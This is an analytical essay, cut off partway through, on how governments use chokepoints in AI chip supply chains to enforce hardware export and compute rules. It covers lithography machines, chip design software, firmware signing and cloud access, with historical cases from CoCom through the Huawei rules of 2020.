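# Using control of chipmaking tools, design software, firmware and cloud access to enforce AI hardware rules

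## What AI chips depend on, and how those inputs can be used to enforce rules

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic behind AI models. A small group of companies supplies the software for designing these chips, the machines for printing them, the memory that sits beside them and the data centres that house them. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, so the governments of those countries can impose rules on people outside their jurisdiction. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to keep advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, away from China. Some researchers want to use it more broadly to enforce compute rules, which limit who may own, rent or use large amounts of AI computing power and for what purposes, or impose duties on those who do.

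An input is a chokepoint if few suppliers make it and buyers cannot replace it quickly. Ecosystem leverage means getting others to follow a rule by making it a condition of access to such inputs.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating chips rather than data or algorithms: a big training run needs a power-hungry facility that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and the number of operations performed is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown any approach centred on hardware. This objection has some merit. As chips and algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability requires less hardware, so controls have to cover more and more equipment to stay as effective. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply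 Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this problem at length. It limits what compute rules can achieve, but doesn't change which suppliers can refuse to sell which products to which buyers.

### From a design to a data centre

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) counts more than 1,000 steps in the production of advanced chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches a customer. Only a few of the production steps are hard to source from another supplier.

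Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI accelerators and has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). Its main competitor, AMD, is also American. Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and the software turns that description into circuits, simulates them, lays them out on the silicon and checks the layout for errors. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). All three are based in the United States, although Siemens EDA belongs to a German group.

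Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, which in practice means TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to the same data, reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Those shares cover cheap chips as well as advanced ones. Taiwan produces 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

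The decisive machine in a foundry is the lithography machine, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 such exposures. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), the newest machines use a laser to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin per second, which produces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs that light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. An EUV machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. ASML also accounts for about 90 percent of shipments of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV)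 immersion machines, which send 193-nanometre light through lenses and a layer of water. ASML itself depends on chokepoint suppliers, including the German optics maker Zeiss and Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right next to it. Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had 58 percent one quarter earlier, so shares can shift quickly even while the number of suppliers stays at three. TSMC also handles packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working unit. Akimitsu puts its share of this work at about 90 percent.

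An AI chip cannot run without firmware, its built-in software. Ansari explains that the maker of Nvidia's H100 accelerator fuses cryptographic keys into the silicon at the factory, and the chip checks at every start that its firmware has a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key decides which firmware the chip will load. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the maker can also switch on rollback protection, which makes the chip reject older versions after an update, so an owner cannot escape new rules by reinstalling old firmware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility of sending changed rules of use to chips as firmware updates, but warns that remote enforcement has serious downsides and may make sense only where the expected harm is extremely high.

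Finally, a cloud provider puts thousands of these chips in a data centre. It owns or leases the chips, supplies the power, cooling and networking, and rents out computing time. Its customers have remote access, which means they use the chips over a network without owning or importing them. According to Fishman, four American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) together hold over 70 percent of the world cloud market.

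### How concentration turns into leverage

Akimitsu puts these layers on a common scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use to measure concentration:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the market share of supplier i. A single supplier with the whole market gives 10,000, and four equal ones give 2,500. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, EDA software 2,030, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography the full 10,000. (The HBM figure uses 2025 shares. The more recent ones above give about 3,900.)

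For enforcing rules, though, it may make more sense to count jurisdictions than firms. A customer whom Amazon turns away can go to Microsoft, but not if a US law binds both. If the four American cloud companies are treated as one seller, the cloud concentration index rises from 1,410 to at least 4,900. The same calculation for the three EDA firms, which share 74 percent of their market, gives about 5,500. The cloud market looks competitive to an antitrust lawyer but much less so to a foreign government, which probably explains why European governments have begun to pay for "sovereign clouds" outside American reach.

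Akimitsu also argues that governments withhold inputs instead of raising their prices because a higher price for a small input barely changes the cost of the final product. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Doubling the price of a material that accounts for one hundredth of a chip's cost therefore makes the chip about 1 percent more expensive, which is too little to make anyone change policy, whereas cutting off the material stops the chip from being made.

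What a government can achieve by controlling these inputs depends on its target. It can weaken a rival state by cutting off supply (denial), or change the rival's behaviour by threatening to do so (coercion). Fishman points out that these goals conflict. A government that wants to deter should let its rival grow dependent and hold the cut-off in reserve, while one that wants to weaken its rival should cut supply now, which leaves it little to threaten with later. In 2021, Khan proposed a plan to do both. The United States and its allies would deny China the tools for making advanced chips, so that China had to keep importing finished ones. They would then allow most commercial chip sales but refuse those for uses such as nuclear weapons design or surveillance.

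Allied governments are a different sort of target, because Washington wants their agreement and does not want to weaken them. The Netherlands decides what ASML may export, and blocking sales to China is expensive for the Dutch because those sales came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of ASML's revenue. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend trying diplomacy first. As a last resort, they would extend the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, to Dutch machines that contain parts like Cymer's. Beijing is pressing the Dutch in the other direction, and its ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, said that Dutch alignment with the American controls "will not be without consequences."

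A government can attach conditions directly to a private company's supplies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists inputs that a future regulator would track, including EUV machines, EDA software, Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers. A firm caught making undeclared transfers could lose future access to them. CNAS would rather offer a reward, exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Both approaches are forms of ecosystem leverage, but the reward has the advantage that the chipmaker gains something by cooperating.

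### What decides whether an input gives leverage

A large market share alone does not create a chokepoint. In January 2020 China supplied about three quarters of America's imported medical masks, and when Beijing curbed exports, shelves emptied. Fishman recounts that within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, ending the dependence. His tests for a chokepoint are a near-monopoly held by one country or a close alliance, no short-term substitute, and the ability to do far more harm to the target than to oneself. By the last test, EUV is a better chokepoint than DUV for the Dutch, because they have sold China no EUV machines and so lose no existing trade by refusing.

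The time a buyer needs to find a substitute varies widely along the chain. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Chinese buyers have begun to replace EDA software from the three big suppliers. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) puts those suppliers' share of the Chinese market at nearly 70 percent, down from around 90 percent about six years earlier. A cloud customer can move to a provider in another country or buy chips instead.

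Stockpiles delay the effect of any cut-off. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading 2024 model on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the October 2022 controls, CSIS notes. Chinese factories also already have several hundred DUV machines, but these need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, so a supplier can still withhold service years after the sale. Nobody can stockpile cloud computing time, so cutting off access takes effect without that delay. A chip, by contrast, keeps working with the firmware it has if updates stop, unless the maker ties its warranty or licence to updates.

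A concentrated supply chain makes violations easier to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the present concentration "a governance asset" and urges governments to preserve it, because inspectors then have fewer factories to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging and EUV machines, but acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Counting chipmaking machines is easier than knowing which chips they make, since SMIC has tested a machine meant for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones by exposing the same layer several times. CNAS found that once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department has a reliable way of knowing who has it.

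Cloud providers already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth the work uses. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but no one has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Splitting a job between providers also makes it harder to detect.

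| | Lithography machines | EDA software | Firmware | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentration** | ASML makes all EUV machines and about 90% of DUV immersion machines | Three firms hold 74% | One key-holder per chip; Nvidia has over 85% of the AI chip market | Four US firms hold over 70% |
| **Time to replace** | Years | Years, but under way in China | The owner has to replace the chip | Short, if a provider elsewhere has capacity |
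| **Stock already held** | Several hundred DUV machines in China | Installed copies | Every chip already sold | None possible |
| **One purchase or continual need** | One purchase, then servicing about twice a year | Continual, for licences and new versions | Updates are optional unless the maker requires them | Continual, by the hour |
| **Can the supplier observe use?** | Where the machine is, but hardly what it prints | Who the customer is, but hardly the finished design | Possible in principle, little used so far | Well, if the customer does not evade |

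Cloud access is the easiest input to monitor and switch off, but also the easiest for a customer to do without. An EUV machine, at the other end of the table, is almost irreplaceable, but once a government has allowed the export of one, it can see little of what the new owner does with it.

### Watching a network and cutting someone off from it

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which argues that globalisation concentrated power, whereas earlier theorists had expected mutual dependence to spread it. New members of a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections,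 so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, and the states where the hubs are located discover later that they can use them to put pressure on others.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 1977 it linked about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank outside it could hardly do international business. A state with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut someone out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the order. In finance, the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make American companies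 hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off.

AI hardware offers both effects at different points. ASML's machines give those who control them almost only the power to exclude, while cloud services and data centre licensing let them see how computing power is used. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai objects to this visibility. Under the US rule it discusses, applicants would have to tell BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, what a data centre is for, who leases computing power there and even the architecture of the models, while learning nothing in return. The analysis calls this one-way transparency, which seems a fair description of the panopticon effect.

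Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips less well than it fits banking. They tested it on finance and the internet, and offer only anecdotal support for extending it to supply chains. SWIFT is hard to leave because a rival network is of little use until thousands of other banks join it. ASML's customers stay because no other company has managed to build its most advanced lithography machines, an engineering problem that a rival can solve with enough money and time, without anyone else's consent. Fishman adds that every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to find a way around it, whereas Farrell and Newman expect hubs to reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Market figures give some support to both views. TSMC's world market share reached a record nearly four years after the American controls began, but the big chip design software (EDA) firms have lost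 ground in China, where customers have the most reason to fear being cut off.

### Why no one holds all the authority

Farrell and Newman also observe that when hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. This is the case for AI chips, and no world body licenses computing power. Ansari places proposals for an international AI agency and for a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The existing controls are national export laws, each binding mainly on exporters within one state's jurisdiction. CSIS recounts that after the October 2022 rules, a US official admitted to Reuters that controls imposed by Washington alone would become less effective over time unless other countries joined.

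The closest thing to a common forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of civilian goods with military uses and then license exports nationally. CSIS describes it as slow by design. Every member, including Russia, must consent to adding an item, and members can usually add items only once a year. Even when the process goes well, an addition can take up to three years, which is longer than many AI chips remain among the most advanced on the market. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, so the arrangement could not single out China even if all its members wanted to.

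Outside Wassenaar, governments rely on their own laws, which differ considerably. The United States can restrict a listed good, a named company (through its Entity List), a particular use, or the work of American citizens abroad, and it claims authority over many foreign-made products. The European Union cannot require controls on chip technology, but Article 9 of its export regulation lets each member state add its own on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch have used that article for lithography. Neither the EU nor its members have an equivalent of the Entity List, so they must use sanctions law to block a named firm. Japan can put equipment on a licence list under a 1949 law, but its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict particular buyers, but their powers are narrower than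 those of the United States. CSIS concludes that the allies mostly have the power to control chipmaking equipment, and that their willingness to use it and their capacity to enforce it matter just as much.

China has copied US economic controls more extensively than any US ally has. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and its October 2024 regulations created a counterpart to the US Entity List. China can now apply export controls to a single country, to any use it considers a danger to its national interests, and to goods outside its borders.

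## 1949–2020: from the Cold War lists to the Huawei rule

From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris to rule on the Western allies' sales of sensitive goods to communist countries. Any member could block another member's export, and AI chip controls have no equivalent committee. CoCom's members argued about what counted as military and suspected each other of protecting their own exporters, much as governments do over chips today.

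### The committee in Paris

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries started it. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. Members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, and argued mostly about the third. CoCom embargoed some goods on that list, let members sell others in limited quantities, and required members to monitor how buyers used the rest and report those sales. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. In 1976 it had 149.

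A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and since decisions had to be unanimous, each country had a veto. The United States cast nearly all the vetoes. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom rejected 31, and the Americans had objected to 30 of those. American firms were also the largest source of requests, mainly because they led the world in computers.

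CoCom could not punish anyone. Each member enforced the rules through its own laws and customs officers, and could cite national interest to go ahead with a sale the committee had refused. A State Department official thought this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments did not bring awkward cases to the committee.

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. This was ecosystem leverage based on aid rather than technology, and it weakened as aid fell and trade grew. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The US never ended a country's aid under the act, partly because it could approve an exception whenever an ally wanted to make a forbidden sale.

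The committee continued after this leverage ended because its members found it useful. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the list gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse if China or the Soviet Union pressed it for strategic goods. Officials in Bonn and Paris complained about American delays but still wanted some common limit on technology sales.

US allies objected more strongly to re-export licences. Under US law, American goods stayed under American jurisdiction after they were sold abroad, so a French company that wanted to resell an American component to Poland had to apply to the US Commerce Department. No other member claimed this power, and some allies regarded it as an infringement of their sovereignty (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). The US later extended this claim much further in the rules that cut off Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and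 telecoms equipment.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for embargoed goods, as a National Academies report recounts. The United States then tried to restrict trade further on its own.

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. The Reagan administration held Moscow partly responsible and suspended licences for high technology exports to the Soviet Union, including oil and gas equipment. The suspension affected a planned pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to equip it, and many of their turbines and compressors used American technology. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) notes that some American officials had disliked the project well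 before martial law. They expected it to help raise Europe's imports of Soviet gas from about 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion by 1988, and feared that Moscow could use the supply for blackmail.

On 18 June 1982 Washington extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms working under American licences. A briefing by the Congressional Research Service (1982) listed the legal questions this raised: whether the United States could regulate companies outside its territory, whether it could do so retroactively, and whether it could override signed contracts. The Europeans also noticed that the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. Japan had a similar grievance. In 1981 its government had agreed, at Reagan's request, that Komatsu would not complete a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviets. Ten days later the Commerce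 Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to make the same export.

European companies began to comply because the American market mattered more to them than one pipeline, but their governments intervened. At the end of July, Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to stop firms from fulfilling existing contracts, and one government after another ordered its companies to ignore the sanctions. France threatened to requisition the plant of Dresser-France, the French subsidiary of an American company, and complete the order itself. Washington barred the offending firms from American trade, but this hurt the American companies that did business with them, and members of Congress began to consider legislation to reverse the measure. On 13 November, Reagan dropped both the June extension and the original pipeline sanctions.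 Over the next six months, European firms signed $1.5 billion of new contracts with the Soviets, while American exporters found European customers wary of depending on them.

Nephew calls the episode a cautionary tale for supporters of unilateral action. It is evidence that pressure on companies works only as long as their governments allow it. But the pipeline equipment was also a poor chokepoint. American government studies concluded that newly industrialised countries could supply most of what the West withheld, and that the Soviets would find a way to pay for the technology they needed. European leaders could therefore argue that defying Washington would make little difference to Soviet power. That argument would have been harder to make about a machine that only one company in the world could build.

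### Eight milling machines in Leningrad

The second crisis started with an unauthorised sale. The Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Making a quieter propeller required a machine that could cut very smooth, complex curves, but CoCom prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once.

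In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviets four nine-axis milling machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. The firms told their licensing authorities that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant, but they went to a naval shipyard in Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a further sale by Toshiba Machine in 1983, of four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

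According to Wrubel, nobody at Japan's trade ministry questioned the first application or noticed that Toshiba shipped a different machine from the one on the permit. The contract included five years of service and spare parts. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to Leningrad to install the equipment, and Western intelligence apparently missed those trips too. Japanese officials said the sale was discovered in 1985, when an employee of the trading firm that had arranged it wrote to CoCom after failing to get paid for his silence. Pentagon officials claimed to have worked it out from other clues. The public didn't learn of the sale until 1987.

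How much harm the machines did is uncertain. One Pentagon official estimated that they saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new submarine detection. King's College London reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to show much more than that the damage far exceeded the price of the machines. Soviet engineers had also made advances in quietening submarines without the stolen technology.

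The response was harsher than anything CoCom itself could have imposed. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The ban also covered spare parts and servicing for machines already delivered. Norway shut Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan lengthened prison terms for violators and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. At the time, Norway had six export licensing officials, compared with 488 in the United States. Nearly three years later, the National Academies found that Japan was committed to a much more rigorous export control system.

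In the pipeline dispute, the allied governments had refused to follow an American rule. Here they had agreed to the rule but had too few people to check what their exporters told them. American pressure was much more effective this time, probably because neither Japan nor Norway wanted to defend the sale.

### Wassenaar and the machine that never shipped

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members in 1996. Members could no longer veto each other's exports, and the founding text leaves every decision to transfer or deny an item to the individual state. Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, explains that one member may sell what another has just refused to sell, a practice called undercutting, but must notify the others within 60 days if the goods are among the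 most sensitive. In 1999 the United States proposed banning undercutting, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the proposal.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. ASML needed the licence because lithography equipment was on the Wassenaar lists. The US government could only try to change the Dutch government's mind, because Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, gave it no veto over the sale.

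The Trump administration first looked for a way to stop the sale under American law. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, officials audited the machine to see whether American components made up more than 25 percent of its value, the level at which the United States could require its own licence. A machine priced at $150 million would have needed more than $37.5 million of controlled American parts to pass that level. One person familiar with the audit said it did not.

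American officials were left with persuasion, and they held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government decided shortly afterwards not to renew the licence.

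Reuters concludes that the pressure "appears to have worked". This is the most natural reading, since the same government had approved the sale a year earlier, but it isn't proven. The Dutch foreign ministry said only that it had sovereign discretion over licences, and the government may have had its own security concerns. It also did not publicly announce a refusal. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020) reports that ASML had applied again in June and was still waiting in January 2020, while China lobbied for approval and the United States lobbied against it. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reports that the American ambassador confirmed that month that the United States wanted to discourage such exports.

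The decision cost the Netherlands relatively little at the time. ASML could still ship older machines, so it expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 anyway. The United States could not force the decision, which the Netherlands made under its own law and a later Dutch government could in principle reverse.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US government acted against Huawei through a legal route that didn't depend on another government's consent. On 16 May 2019 it put the company on the Entity List, which meant that anyone sending Huawei an item "subject to the EAR", the US Export Administration Regulations, needed a licence from BIS at the Commerce Department. A temporary general licence still permitted some dealings, such as support for existing networks. The listing didn't cover goods outside the EAR, which turned out to include most of the chips Huawei bought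 from foreign factories.

The EAR covers anything made in the United States, wherever it goes, and anything that passes through the country. Goods made elsewhere can be covered under two main tests, each based on a different kind of American contribution.

The de minimis rule is about ingredients. An exporter adds up the American parts and software inside the foreign product, counting only those that would themselves need a licence for the destination, and divides by the product's price:

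US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign product

The threshold is usually 25 percent for China, and it is 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. Above the threshold, the whole product falls under US law. In November 2019, officials were considering a lower threshold for some cases. A 2026 bill, the MATCH Act, would set a threshold of zero.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts if someone used American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant that was itself the product of American technology. CSIS points out that US allies often have no equivalent rule.

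For example, engineers at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit in Shenzhen, might lay out a phone processor with American EDA software and send the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC would print the circuits with Dutch lithography machines, but use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect many of the layers. It would then ship the finished chips to China.

Under the de minimis test, the chip's US content is zero percent or close to it. The EDA software on HiSilicon's computers and the etching machine in the factory are indispensable to making the chip, but their value does not count because neither becomes part of it.

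In 2019, the direct product rule applied only if both the American technology and the product made with it were subject to national security controls. An ordinary phone processor was not, so it was outside American jurisdiction, and TSMC could sell it to a company on the Entity List without a US license.

BIS saw this as a loophole. The Commerce Department complained that Huawei had continued to order chips from overseas foundries that used American software and technology, according to a statement summarised in EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*. On 15 May 2020, BIS rewrote the rule for Huawei alone, adding a "footnote 1" to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its listed affiliates and creating a special direct product rule for companies with that footnote. The control applies when there is knowledge that a foreign-made item is destined for such a company, according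 to the official summary reproduced in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security May 19, 2020* (2020).

The new rule no longer required the chip to be sensitive. It covered anything Huawei designed or produced with listed types of American software or technology. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* gives semiconductor designs as an example. The rule also covered anything a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs with equipment derived from American technology. The listed software included ordinary chip design programs that exporters could otherwise send to China without a licence.

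In the example, American law covers both the design, because HiSilicon used American EDA software, and the chip, because TSMC made it from that design with American equipment. Whoever exports the chip to Huawei, here TSMC, must get a licence once it knows where the chip is going. The rule applies even if the exporter is not American and the whole transaction takes place outside the United States.

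### The August rule

The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had helped to design. Huawei could still buy a finished processor from a company like MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that sells to many phone makers, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines.

On 17 August 2020 BIS removed the design condition. Sellers then needed a licence if they knew that a chip made with the listed American tools would go into anything Huawei produced, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to the sale. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) describes a companion rule that applies the licence requirement whether a listed company is the purchaser, intermediary, recipient or final user. This blocked the simplest way around the listing, which was to have an unlisted firm receive the goods for Huawei. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list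 and let most of the temporary licence lapse.

Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Commerce tightens export control rules* explains that, under the Huawei rule, a "major component" of a factory means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and that even unfinished wafers count as products. If a production line had even one essential American machine, the rule therefore covered everything made on that line that was going to Huawei.

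| Rule | Processor designed by Huawei, made at TSMC | Processor designed by MediaTek, made at TSMC, sold to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis (25%) | Outside US law: no American parts inside | Outside US law |
| Direct product rule before May 2020 | Outside, unless the chip has national security controls | Outside, with the same exception |
| Direct product rule of May 2020 | Licence required | Still outside |
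| Direct product rule of August 2020 | Licence required | Licence required |

### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's revenue allows a rough comparison of the policy's two stages. In 2019, when the company was on the Entity List for more than half the year but could still buy from TSMC, its revenue rose 19 percent to 859 billion yuan. In 2020 it rose 4 percent to 891 billion. In 2021, the first full year under the new rules, it fell 29 percent to 637 billion.

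Huawei's chip supply fell further and faster. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after 15 May 2020. BIS let chips already in production ship for another 120 days, so Huawei stockpiled chips over the summer until deliveries ended in mid-September. The research firm Gartner put HiSilicon's revenue at $8.2 billion in 2020 and $1.5 billion in 2021, a drop of 81 percent.

The pattern of losses suggests that a lack of chips was the main cause of the fall in Huawei's revenue. Revenue from phones and other consumer products, which need the newest processors, fell by about half in 2021. Revenue from telecoms operators, whose equipment can use older chips and draw on stocks for longer, fell by only 7 percent. Part of the fall had other causes. Huawei's phones had lost Google's apps in 2019, and several countries were excluding its network equipment. Huawei also lost the revenue of its cheaper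 phone brand, Honor, which it sold in November 2020 because it could no longer get components for it.

Huawei survived and reported a higher profit in 2021, helped by the sale of Honor. BIS also granted some licences, including one in late 2020 that let Qualcomm sell processors to Huawei for 4G phones, but not 5G ones. Licensing made the rule more adjustable than a ban, because Washington could decide how advanced a phone Huawei could make.

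The rule cost TSMC little. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019, but other customers took over the capacity and TSMC's sales rose by a quarter in 2020. Fishman's test compares a restriction's harm to the target with its harm to the side imposing it, and by that measure the rule was about as favorable as a chokepoint can be.

### The argument over jurisdiction

The legal objection to such rules has changed little since the pipeline dispute. A state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. A Taiwanese company selling a chip from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer fits neither category. In a formal protest in August 1982, the European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so selling a machine abroad does not give the seller's government authority over everyone who later uses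 it. That September, a court in The Hague agreed and ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American group, to deliver equipment destined for the Soviet Union despite the American embargo. The court rejected the firm's American ownership, a threat to American security and effects inside the United States as grounds for applying the embargo to the firm.

The United States answers that it is regulating the use of its own technology. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Department of Commerce Tightens Entity List Restrictions and Adds Huawei Entities* quotes BIS as saying, when it announced the August 2020 rules, that Huawei had "worked through third parties to harness U.S. technology" against American security interests. On this view, an Entity Listing would be pointless if the listed company could pay a foundry to use the American tools for it, and a foundry that dislikes the conditions is free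 to buy its machines elsewhere.

The first part of this reply explains well why the old rule failed. The second part is weaker, because TSMC had bought much of its equipment before the condition existed, and no advanced factory could have run without American machines in 2020. BIS avoided one of the mistakes of 1982, since the 120-day period spared chips already in production. But the objection that one country should not make law for companies in another applies equally to the Huawei rules and the pipeline sanctions.

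Washington did not need a Taiwanese court to enforce the Huawei rule. A foundry that ignored it risked losing American machines, spare parts and software, as well as American customers, who provided around 60 percent of TSMC's revenue. Taiwan's government could have told TSMC to honour its contracts, as France did with Dresser-France in 1982, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and had no interest in strengthening a large Chinese technology company. Washington has been more careful with suppliers whose governments might react as the Europeans did in 1982, and it later exempted the Netherlands and Japan from some extensions of the direct product rule.

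## 2022–2024: the United States, Japan and the Netherlands align their controls

The Huawei rules stopped one company from buying chips made abroad, but most Chinese foundries could still buy machines for making such chips at home. On 7 October 2022 BIS extended American controls to those machines throughout China. Dutch and Japanese companies sold many machines that American law did not cover, so the United States spent much of the next two years getting the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching rules.

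### Machines, factories and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted equipment by item, by end use and by the nationality of the people involved. The item control required a licence to send China any equipment listed in a new category, 3B090. Many of the listed machines deposit very thin layers of metal, such as the cobalt in a chip's wiring.

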